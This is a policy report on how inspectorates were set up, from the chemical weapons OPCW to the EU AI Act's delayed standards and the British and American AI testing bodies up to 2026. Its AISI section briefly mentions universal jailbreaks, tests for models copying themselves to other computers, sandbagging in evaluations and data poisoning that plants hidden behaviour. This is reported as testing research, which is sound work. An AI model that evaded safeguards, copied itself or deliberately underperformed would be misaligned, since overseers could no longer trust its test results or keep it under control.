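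Ratification took longer than the planners had allowed for. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Stock counted only four ratifications by the end of 1993, from Fiji, Mauritius, the Seychelles and Sweden, and warned that the commission might not find enough people to fill its posts. Hungary supplied the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, more than two years after the earliest date in the commission's plan. The first-phase budgets for 1995 and 1996 alone totalled 52 million Dutch guilders, and every year the commission also had to review a second budget for the phase that had not yet begun.

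Once Hungary's ratification fixed the date, the 180 days until the Convention took effect were too few to train the inspectors. Their course lasted 20 weeks, which left 40 days to get the trainees to the Netherlands. They started in early January 1997, more than two months after the ratification, so the course could not end before late May. The last practice inspections took place after the Convention was in force. By 11 April the commission had also filled only 175 of its 229 staff posts, so about half of the 106 new posts were still empty.

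Training the inspectors in 1995 would have avoided this rush, but the commission would have had to pay them for two years while they had nothing to inspect. Selecting them early and asking them to wait would have been cheaper, though good candidates might have taken other jobs.

The commission did not know which countries would be members either. The US Senate approved the Convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. American sites accounted for 77% of the days that inspectors worked that year, so if the Senate had rejected the Convention, most of the new inspectors would have had little to do.

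### The course

The commission had no training centre of its own and relied on its member states, whose courses it could certify. The first group trained at 24 locations in 14 countries, according to the OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). China, the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Japan, Romania and Slovakia opened facilities to the trainees for practice inspections.

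Of the 148 people who started, 135 finished. The OPCW hired 111 of them when the Convention took effect:

| Speciality | Inspectors |
|---|---|
| Chemical production technologists and industrial chemists | 42 |
| Chemical munitions specialists | 29 |
| Analytical chemists | 17 |
| Chemical production logisticians | 14 |
| Paramedics and medical specialists | 9 |

The other 24 graduates came from countries that had not yet ratified the treaty, so the OPCW did not hire them at first. It hired 14 of them later in 1997, a year in which its membership grew from 87 to 105.

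The 20-week training course was short compared with the one to three years that American agencies need to qualify an inspector. The trainees were already specialists, and they would work in teams. Even so, the OPCW could not have waited until the Convention took effect to start training them, because the course took 140 days and the OPCW had to inspect every declared weapons factory within the first 120 days.

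### What was ready and what was not

The commission made all its decisions by consensus and eventually had 162 member states. It did best on practical matters such as buildings and equipment. Its final report lists 63 unresolved items, many about what inspectors could do on site.

| | Ready in April 1997 | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | About 15,000 items, three-quarters of them in use on the course | The formal list of approved equipment |
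| Laboratories | The OPCW's own laboratory, open since September 1996, and tests for selecting national ones | How to protect secrets in samples sent to outside laboratories |
| Inspection methods | Guidelines for destruction plants; criteria for how often to visit weapons stores | Guidelines for weapons factories, old weapons and suspected violations |
| Agreements with sites | Some criteria and draft procedures | Model agreements for every main type of site |
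| Staff and money | Draft financial regulations; trainees nearly qualified | Staff rules and the 1997 budget |

Some of the open questions were technical, such as how to treat plants that process castor beans, the source of the poison ricin. Governments also had not agreed on basic questions, such as exactly what "chemical weapon" meant in parts of the treaty and who would pay for inspecting the weapons.

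The members' first conference settled the budget and the equipment list between 6 and 23 May, partly by adopting work that the commission had prepared. But in 2003, after ten years of work, the members still had no agreed procedure for protecting samples sent away for analysis.

### The first seven months

The first inspection ran from 1 to 4 June 1997 at a chemical weapons destruction plant in Tooele, Utah. By the end of the year the OPCW had completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries, according to its *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). It visited all 34 declared weapons factories on time and all 26 declared weapons stores by 11 November. Inspectors spent about 61% of their working days watching the United States destroy its weapons, because they stayed permanently at three of the destruction plants.

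The inspectors were busy, averaging 68 days on site in seven months. That is a rate of 117 days a year, just below the 120 that the OPCW's health and safety staff recommended.

Inspectors left much of their equipment in The Hague. They took no analytical instruments on any inspection in 1997, partly because staff were still modifying and testing the main instrument. They used the host country's instruments when they needed a sample analysed. On 37 inspections the host also restricted other approved equipment, often because it did not meet domestic standards. Buying 15,000 items early had been useful for training, but inspectors did not have the right to use them everywhere.

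Member states were less prepared than the inspectorate. Each had to declare its relevant sites within 30 days, but only 31 of 87 did so. The OPCW had planned to process the declarations electronically, but a security audit found problems with the computer system. Staff had to photocopy the declarations and process them on paper, which took far more of their time than the commission had expected.

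The planners had also overestimated the number of industrial sites:

| Type of site | Number assumed | Declared by the end of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants handling important ingredients of chemical weapons | 950 | 265 |
| Plants making common industrial chemicals that could be misused | 1,500 | 394 |
| Plants making other organic chemicals | 15,000 | 3,589 |

Some of the gap arose because 32 of the 105 members had filed no declarations by December. Governments disagreed about how much of it came from bad estimates. The mistake did little harm in 1997 because almost all the work was at weapons sites, but an organisation that had hired to match these forecasts would have had far too many industrial inspectors.

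Members paid late, so the OPCW was short of cash from May to August and postponed hiring and purchases. When the money arrived, the OPCW had too few personnel and procurement staff to spend it, and it ended the year with 36 million guilders left over from a budget of 89 million.

### The second intake

According to the OPCW, a second group of 79 trainees, chosen from up to 1,500 applicants, began a similar course in January 1998. Twelve countries besides the Netherlands hosted parts of it, including Russia, India and France. The OPCW had 205 inspectors by the end of 1998.

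The number of inspectors then fell to 173 by the end of 2002. By then the OPCW had carried out 1,327 inspections in 51 countries, or about 240 a year since 1998, counting each change of team at the destruction plants as an inspection. The total was lower than planned because destruction fell behind schedule, countries declared sites late and, from 2000, the OPCW was short of money. Inspections of American industry began only in May 2000, three years after the first visit to Utah.

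Any member of the OPCW can request a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. This is one of the OPCW's strongest powers, but no country had used it by 2003. The OPCW kept a team ready and held exercises, but admitted in its own review that sending a large team with heavy equipment at short notice was difficult.

### Two other ways to start early

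The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States, China and India, whereas any 65 countries could bring the Chemical Weapons Convention into force. The test-ban treaty's preparatory commission in Vienna has nevertheless built most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves, and test the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

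Governments got useful monitoring decades before the treaty could bind them, because a station can detect an explosion in a country that has not agreed to be monitored. But the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, so the commission can train for them but cannot carry one out. After 30 years the commission is still a temporary body, and it depends on countries continuing to pay for a treaty that some of them have not ratified.

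The UN Special Commission, which worked alongside the IAEA in Iraq, was much faster. The Security Council ordered the inspections on 3 April 1991, and the first nuclear inspectors arrived about six weeks later, in mid-May. The Special Commission's first chemical weapons team followed in June. The commission had no time to recruit and train permanent staff, so it borrowed experts from national governments, which usually kept paying their salaries.

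The Special Commission had more legal power than the OPCW because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on Iraq after its defeat. It sacrificed independence and permanence for speed. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and they left the country in December 1998 and never returned. In 1999, press reports that American intelligence had used the inspections for its own purposes badly damaged the commission's reputation. Later that year, the Security Council replaced it with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees.

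An inspectorate can borrow experts in an emergency if somebody has already trained them. The Special Commission could find chemical weapons specialists quickly because several armies employed them. Its speed also depended on Iraq's defeat, because a government that had not just lost a war would probably have refused to admit inspectors on the same terms.

### The five dates

| Date | Chemical weapons inspection | Time since mandate |
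|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 1968, the start of negotiations | – |
| Mandate | 29 April 1997, the Convention takes effect | – |
| First operation | 1 June 1997, the inspection in Utah | 33 days |
| Working scale | November 1997, for declared weapons sites | under 7 months |
| First correction | June 2018, the power to name those responsible for attacks | 21 years |

The date for working scale is based on when the OPCW met its inspection deadlines with its own staff. Industrial inspections took longer, and the earliest reasonable date for them is probably 2000. Which change counts as the first correction is also a judgement. After chemical attacks in Syria, OPCW investigators could establish whether somebody had used a chemical weapon but had no authority of their own to say who. Members voted in 2018 to give them that authority.

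The 33-day figure makes the OPCW look faster than it was because it leaves out the preparatory commission's work. The first inspection came almost four and a half years after the treaty opened for signature. The IAEA took only about a year longer, counting from the approval of its statute. But the OPCW then visited more than 100 sites within seven months, far more than the IAEA had covered two years after its first inspection.

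## Writing technical standards and the delay in the EU AI Act

The chemical weapons inspectors could start quickly, partly because chemists already knew how to identify a nerve agent. AI inspectors have few tests that are as well established. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before anyone had agreed on most of the tests needed to enforce it. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's main duties to give the people writing those tests more time.

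### Why an inspector needs an agreed test

The Act's strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, border control or medical devices. Among other duties, their makers must look for harmful bias, but the Act does not specify how to measure it.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are suitable. An AI system shortlists 40 of the suitable men, 20 of the suitable women and nobody else. One inspector compares all the applicants and finds that the system was twice as likely to shortlist a man. Another compares only the suitable applicants and finds no difference, because the system shortlisted 80% of each group. Both calculations are correct, but the inspectors would reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

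An agreed test settles the choice of measure in advance. The company can run the test before selling the product, and the result does not depend on which inspector assesses it. But choosing between these two measures also means deciding what counts as fair, so it matters who writes the test.

### How a standard becomes part of the law

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards. CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN most other fields, as Euronews (2024) explains. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Britain and Türkiye. A standard normally goes through six steps:

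1. *Proposal.* The members agree to start work on a subject.
2. *Working draft.* A small group of experts writes the text.
3. *Committee consensus.* The wider committee comments, and the experts revise the draft until most objections are resolved.
4. *Public enquiry.* The national bodies collect comments from anyone interested.
5. *Formal vote.* The national bodies vote on the final text.
6. *Publication.* Every national body has to adopt the standard without changes.

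Since 1985 many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. This adds three steps to the process of producing a standard. Before drafting starts, the European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. When the standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law, including whether its tests are reproducible and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission described these steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

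Citation turns the document into a *harmonised standard* with legal effect. Authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. Companies can prove compliance in another way, but they then have to work out for themselves what evidence would be enough.

Setting a standard in the EU takes six years on average. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

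### The record since 2023

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The original deadline for the standards was April 2025 (JTC 21 presentation in Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). That was 23 months after the Commission's request, less than a third of the average time.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due by April 2025 |
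| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds faults |
| Second quarter of 2025 | A new request moves the deadline to August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| October 2025 | The first draft goes to public enquiry |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard |
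| October 2026 | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal |

Short-term forecasts were missed too. In April 2025 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee, reported that drafts should start going to public enquiry over the summer (*AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025)). The first went in October. CEN and CENELEC then expected the risk management draft to follow "soon" (*The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*), but it did not go to public enquiry until May 2026.

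The table below uses the July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, and adds later news about the first standard. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to public enquiry May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In development, July 2026 |
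| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

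The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was 41 months after the first request, which was slow compared with the deadline but well under the six-year average for a European standard, if that average covers the same steps.

EN 18286 is about how a company organises itself. The draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) covers matters such as staff responsibilities, documents, suppliers and reporting serious incidents. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the standard gives a presumption of compliance only with the Act's article on quality management. An inspector can use it to check a company's procedures, but not to decide whether a hiring system is biased. The standards that should help with that were still drafts in July.

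### Why the standards were late

The request covers subjects from data quality to cybersecurity, and the same standards have to work for a system that screens job applicants and one that helps run a power grid. The standards also depend on each other. When the quality management draft went to public enquiry, it referred readers to the risk management draft, which was still being written. In its February 2025 review, the Commission found problems with how the drafts fitted together.

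*The science of testing AI is immature.* The committee described its standards as highly complex and the first of their kind. The Commission's review also criticized the level of detail in the technical requirements. Borrowing an existing standard did not always help. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, was available from 2023, but the Commission decided it could not support the Act's article on quality management because "risk" has a different meaning in each. In the Act, it mainly concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights.

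Reaching consensus on standards takes time. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, two draft standards went to a committee ballot in June 2025 and received many comments. The experts had to hold meetings to resolve the comments, and the public enquiry was still to come.

*Experienced drafters were scarce.* The committee had enough volunteers, but it reported that many of them were new to writing standards. They probably took up experienced colleagues' time, as trainee inspectors do. Smaller organisations also struggled to take part. In a presentation published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) complained that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part, and that it did not have an expert for each of the 34 national bodies. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards,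 which is less than €11,000 for each national body.

The committee received its request for standards 14 months before the EU published the final Act, so its experts spent much of the original 23 months writing standards for a law that could still change. The Commission was still drafting the amended request in December 2024, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 6* (2024).

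The law's late completion can explain most of the first extension of 16 months, but not why nine of the ten standards were still unfinished a month before the second deadline. By then the experts had been working with the final text for two years. The first deadline was also unrealistic, so some of the delay came from a planning error by the Commission and the two organisations that accepted its request.

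### The shortcut and its critics

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on what they called exceptional and temporary measures (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They asked the committee to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish the six most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would see these drafts only for information and final comments. The boards also decided to skip the formal vote on any standard whose public enquiry had a positive result.

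The small group should save time because fewer people have to agree on each sentence. Skipping the vote is riskier, because the experts then deal with comments from the public enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If somebody points out a serious flaw, CEN and CENELEC could publish the flawed text and correct it later. The Commission could still refuse to cite the text, but that would delay the standard again.

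CEN and CENELEC responded to such concerns by saying that the working groups would still see every draft and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. They also pointed to a task group that helps smaller organisations take part. ETUC leads that group and has the right to give a formal opinion on a standard, but in its presentation it described this right as having "limited teeth".

A campaign group, Corporate Europe Observatory, had already complained to the Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominated the committee. The Commission responded with a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half the members. But it admitted that it had no official figures and could not see which companies the experts worked for, so outsiders cannot properly check either claim.

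The Commission rejected the group's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own advisers, because those rules would exclude companies that make AI systems, and the committee needs their technical knowledge. This is a reasonable objection to excluding the companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

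### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems used in sensitive areas were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for systems built into regulated products a year later. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these dates, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed both. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates, and Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the length of each delay:

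| High-risk systems | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education or policing | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products such as toys or medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that companies needed standards and guidelines before the duties began. "This is not about backing down from the rules," she said, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* also said that many businesses could not realistically meet the original date without standards and final guidance. Mark Weir of Check Point Software, a cybersecurity company, told ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’* that even well-intentioned organisations struggle to apply broad principles consistently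 without clear guidance.

If a legislature postpones duties whenever standards are late, companies also have less reason to finish the standards on time. Companies that make AI systems help to write the standards, so some of them could benefit from a delay they had helped to cause. TRT World mentions reports that large technology companies had lobbied the EU to relax its rules, but there is no public evidence that anyone slowed the standards work on purpose.

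The postponement may also exempt some systems permanently. According to Mondaq, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. A company that introduces a hiring system in early 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as it makes no significant changes to the design.

Companies that prepared for August 2026 get little in return. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a member of JTC 21 urges them to keep preparing because the requirements have not changed. The member also points out that harmonised standards are only one way to comply, so the Act could have applied without them.

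Some delay was probably necessary for duties that depend on difficult tests, such as those for accuracy and bias. The delay is harder to justify for quality management, because CEN and CENELEC had adopted a standard for it before the Omnibus took effect. The law still postponed this duty along with all the others. Legislators could have started each duty a fixed time after the Commission cited the standard for it. Companies would have had more dates to track, but the simpler duties could have started earlier.

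As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if harmonised standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do this, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Its October reform proposal would clarify when it can use common specifications and set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests.

The new dates are also tight. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it around May 2027, leaving companies about seven months to apply it before the first of the new dates. At that pace, a draft that enters public enquiry after December 2026 would miss that date, unless skipping the formal vote saves enough time.

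Governments can start regulating before every standard is finished. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the World Bank has advised governments not to wait for standards to mature before they regulate AI agents. It also notes that standards cannot determine who inspects companies or what the penalties are. A government can settle those questions, and hire and train its inspectors, while experts are still debating the tests.

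### The general-purpose AI code of practice

The EU took a faster route for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Independent experts wrote a code of practice in under a year, after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. The European Commission has endorsed the code, according to its *General FAQ*. Companies can choose whether to sign it.

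The drafters had an easier job than JTC 21 in some ways. Only a few companies make the most advanced models, and the drafters did not need the agreement of 34 national bodies. They also left more of the detail to the companies. Under the code, makers of the most powerful models are to evaluate them for serious risks, but there is no fixed set of tests with pass marks.

The code also has less legal effect than a harmonised standard. Under the Act, companies can use the code to show that they comply until a standard is available, but only the standard would give them a presumption of compliance.

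Parts of the code still need interpretation. Commitment 8 requires companies to divide up four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that it works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analysed this requirement using the methods lawyers apply to statutes, and gave companies a detailed checklist. A formal standard might have needed explaining too, but its drafters would have had to resolve more of these questions before publication.

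For fast-changing models, a code that is ready in a year is probably more useful than a standard that takes three or more. The code gives companies common duties early, and experience with it can show which tests are worth turning into a standard. Until there is a standard, two evaluators can still test the same model in different ways and disagree about whether it is safe.

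## How fast AI testing bodies were built, 2023 to 2026

Governments started testing AI models without waiting for agreed standards. Britain and the United States set up bodies for this in 2023, and the EU and Japan followed in early 2024. The British and American bodies each tested an unreleased model within about 14 months. That was quicker than the first reactor permit or the IAEA's first inspection, though slower than the first aviation inspection. But neither body can make a company hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

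### Britain's institute

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, gave it £100 million and appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as its chair that June. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government did this before any disaster had happened. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes the summit's concern as the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Ministers used powers and money they already had, so the institute did not need new legislation, which took 18 of the 57 months in the hypothetical testing body's schedule.

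By May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce's launch, the institute had more than 30 researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By comparison, the US Chemical Safety Board had only 39 staff of all kinds ten years after it opened. The institute had also released Inspect, its software for testing models, and announced an office in San Francisco, close to several companies whose models it wanted to test.

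Getting access to unreleased models took longer. The institute's first published results came from an April 2024 exercise on models already public, which tested their skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, their ability to act on their own, and the strength of their safeguards. Companies had voluntarily agreed at Bletchley to testing before release, but MPs were concerned about reports that the institute could not get some of the models, according to Computer Weekly. By June 2024 the institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

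The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, who was then its director. Its work now goes well beyond the four areas of its first exercise:

- *Safeguards.* Testers try to make a model break its own rules. Work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks found dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different subjects.
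- *Loss of control.* One set of tasks looks for early signs that a model could copy itself to other computers. Researchers are also trying to detect sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it could.
- *Persuasion.* An experiment with more than 76,000 people measured what makes AI systems persuasive.
- *Tampering.* A study with Anthropic showed that corrupting a tiny part of the training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model.

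These are Beaumont's claims about his own institute's achievements, but outside evidence supports some of them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found.

By October 2026 the institute had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Its technical staff had therefore more than tripled in under two and a half years. The institute paid well for a public body, could recruit from almost any country, and had a budget that kept growing.

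### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, and named its first director in February 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that August to let it test their models. By October, less than a year after it was set up, it and the British institute had tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release.

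The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Congress had given it $10 million in each of three fiscal years, so an evaluation would have cost less than $750,000 on average even if the centre had spent all that money on them. Its productivity is hard to compare with AISI's because AISI counted models, and one model can go through several evaluations.

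The centre has had strong staff throughout, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Its problems in 2026 came from above:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removes the new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days |
| May | The Commerce Department deletes details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website |
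| June | The administration stops the centre from publishing its assessments of models |
| July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns after three months |
| August | Members of Congress start asking why the reports have stopped |
| October | News reports describe a plan to move three senior officials to the White House |

Transformer reported the first three events and attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. After Fall left, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press (2026, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*).

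Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still evaluating models as it had under President Biden. But outsiders can no longer check the quality of its work, and other testing bodies can learn from its results only if the centre shares them privately.

Published comparisons of the British and American budgets differ. The Associated Press reports that AISI has about eight times as much money as the US centre, while Transformer puts the ratio at almost six. Both can be right because they count different money. Britain's 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million, according to Out-Law News. Over four years that would be £60 million a year, or about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is eight times the American appropriation.

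Transformer put the US centre's funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million ($88 million), just under six times as much. The centre's appropriation alone, about $10 million, is a better basis for comparison because the loan runs out after two years. By that measure, AISI has eight to nine times as much money.

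The funding gap between AISI and the US centre is about to grow. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about 16 times what Congress gives the US centre in a year.

### The EU AI Office and Japan's institute

The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024 and later that year planned to staff it with more than 140 people. This figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical staff, so it is not comparable with AISI's hundred experts.

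Unlike the other bodies here, the AI Office has legal power over the companies that make general-purpose models. Their duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 30 months after its creation. The Act gives it three kinds of power:

1. It can demand documents and information from a company.
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
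3. It can tell a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But companies do not need the Office's approval to release a model, so the Office is closer to an inspectorate than to the FDA. By November 2026 it had held its enforcement powers for only three months, which is too short to judge whether its staff can use them well.

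Japan took a more modest approach. It opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside an existing government technology agency, and that September the institute published guides to evaluating AI systems and to attacking them to find weaknesses. Guides are a sensible first product for a country with few frontier AI companies, because writing them takes much less time than building a laboratory and does not require access to unreleased models. However, the Japanese government cannot learn from them what a particular new model can do.

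### When access depends on consent

AISI can easily lose access to new models before their release. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also noted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

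The White House was partly responsible for the restrictions. Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed official said the White House wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That concern is reasonable if a model is good at hacking, but Britain also needs to secure its own systems.

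On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain had kept pre-release access to the most powerful models, after weeks of talks with the US government and the companies. AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described this as a resumption of testing. The disruption had lasted about six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

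A six-week delay matters because these tests give only a few months of early warning. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared hacking skills in closed models, which only their makers can run, with those in open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If AISI gets a closed model six weeks late, it loses between a fifth and a third of the time before many more people have similar capabilities.

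The institute's access therefore depends on the companies, and in practice on the American government too. A British law could remove only part of this dependence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, notes that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a company could refuse, give up those sales, and still develop the model and sell it elsewhere.

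The EU's powers have the same limit, although companies would lose a much bigger market by leaving Europe. The United States could do more, because its domestic law could require the companies that matter most to provide access. It has not done so, and the centre's testing agreements are voluntary.

Voluntary access still has advantages. A company that trusts its testers may show them more than the law requires, and AISI has worked with developers on research that an inspector could not have ordered. Google DeepMind, for example, signed a partnership with AISI in late 2025 that covers shared data and joint publications. But trust is least useful when the company and the testers disagree about whether a model is safe, which is when a government most needs to see the evidence.

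### Whether anyone acts on the results

AISI's tests have influenced companies more than governments. When its testers find a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can fix the problem before release. It usually has good reason to, because the fix costs little and prevents a public failure.

Companies are harder to influence when following advice would lose them money. The parliamentary committee noted that AISI cannot guarantee any action when its safety assessment differs from a company's. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, had already argued in *Safety first?* in 2024 that the voluntary approach was failing to provide adequate assurance and that AISI needed statutory powers.

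AISI also has influence inside the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Transformer, these ties give it more influence than its American counterpart, though neither has regulatory powers.

The American centre had its clearest chance to influence a decision in 2026, when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model involved only days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. Transformer reports that senior White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders then fought over the outcome, and that the tests had little effect. This account relies partly on unnamed sources, but it fits the centre's weak legal position,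 since no one in the government has to ask for its advice or follow it.

Moving the centre's leaders closer to the White House might help with that. The Information reported the plan, and Reuters relayed it in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The three officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

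Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think the centre would gain prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Working near the president would give the centre more chances to offer advice, but would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a reassuring result came from the tests or from the White House. The centre could reduce this doubt by resuming publication of its results, with sensitive details removed.

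Another obstacle is the lack of a standard way to test AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, an expert on evaluating agents, gave the Associated Press the example of one that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Testers have to examine every step, which takes far more work than checking the result. A government is less likely to stop a release over test results that the company can plausibly dispute.

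### Whether the bodies will last

Britain's institute has little more legal protection than the American one. It is part of a ministry, so ministers could close it without Parliament repealing a law. The government once promised to put it on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By November 2026 Britain still had no law on the safety of the most advanced models.

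AISI has had political support. It has survived a change of government, a new name and at least two changes of director, and its funding has increased. The American centre also went through a change of president and several changes of name and director, and its budget stayed flat. New directors and names therefore seem less damaging than a government that does not want to hear from its testers. This compares only two bodies over three years, and British politics could change too.

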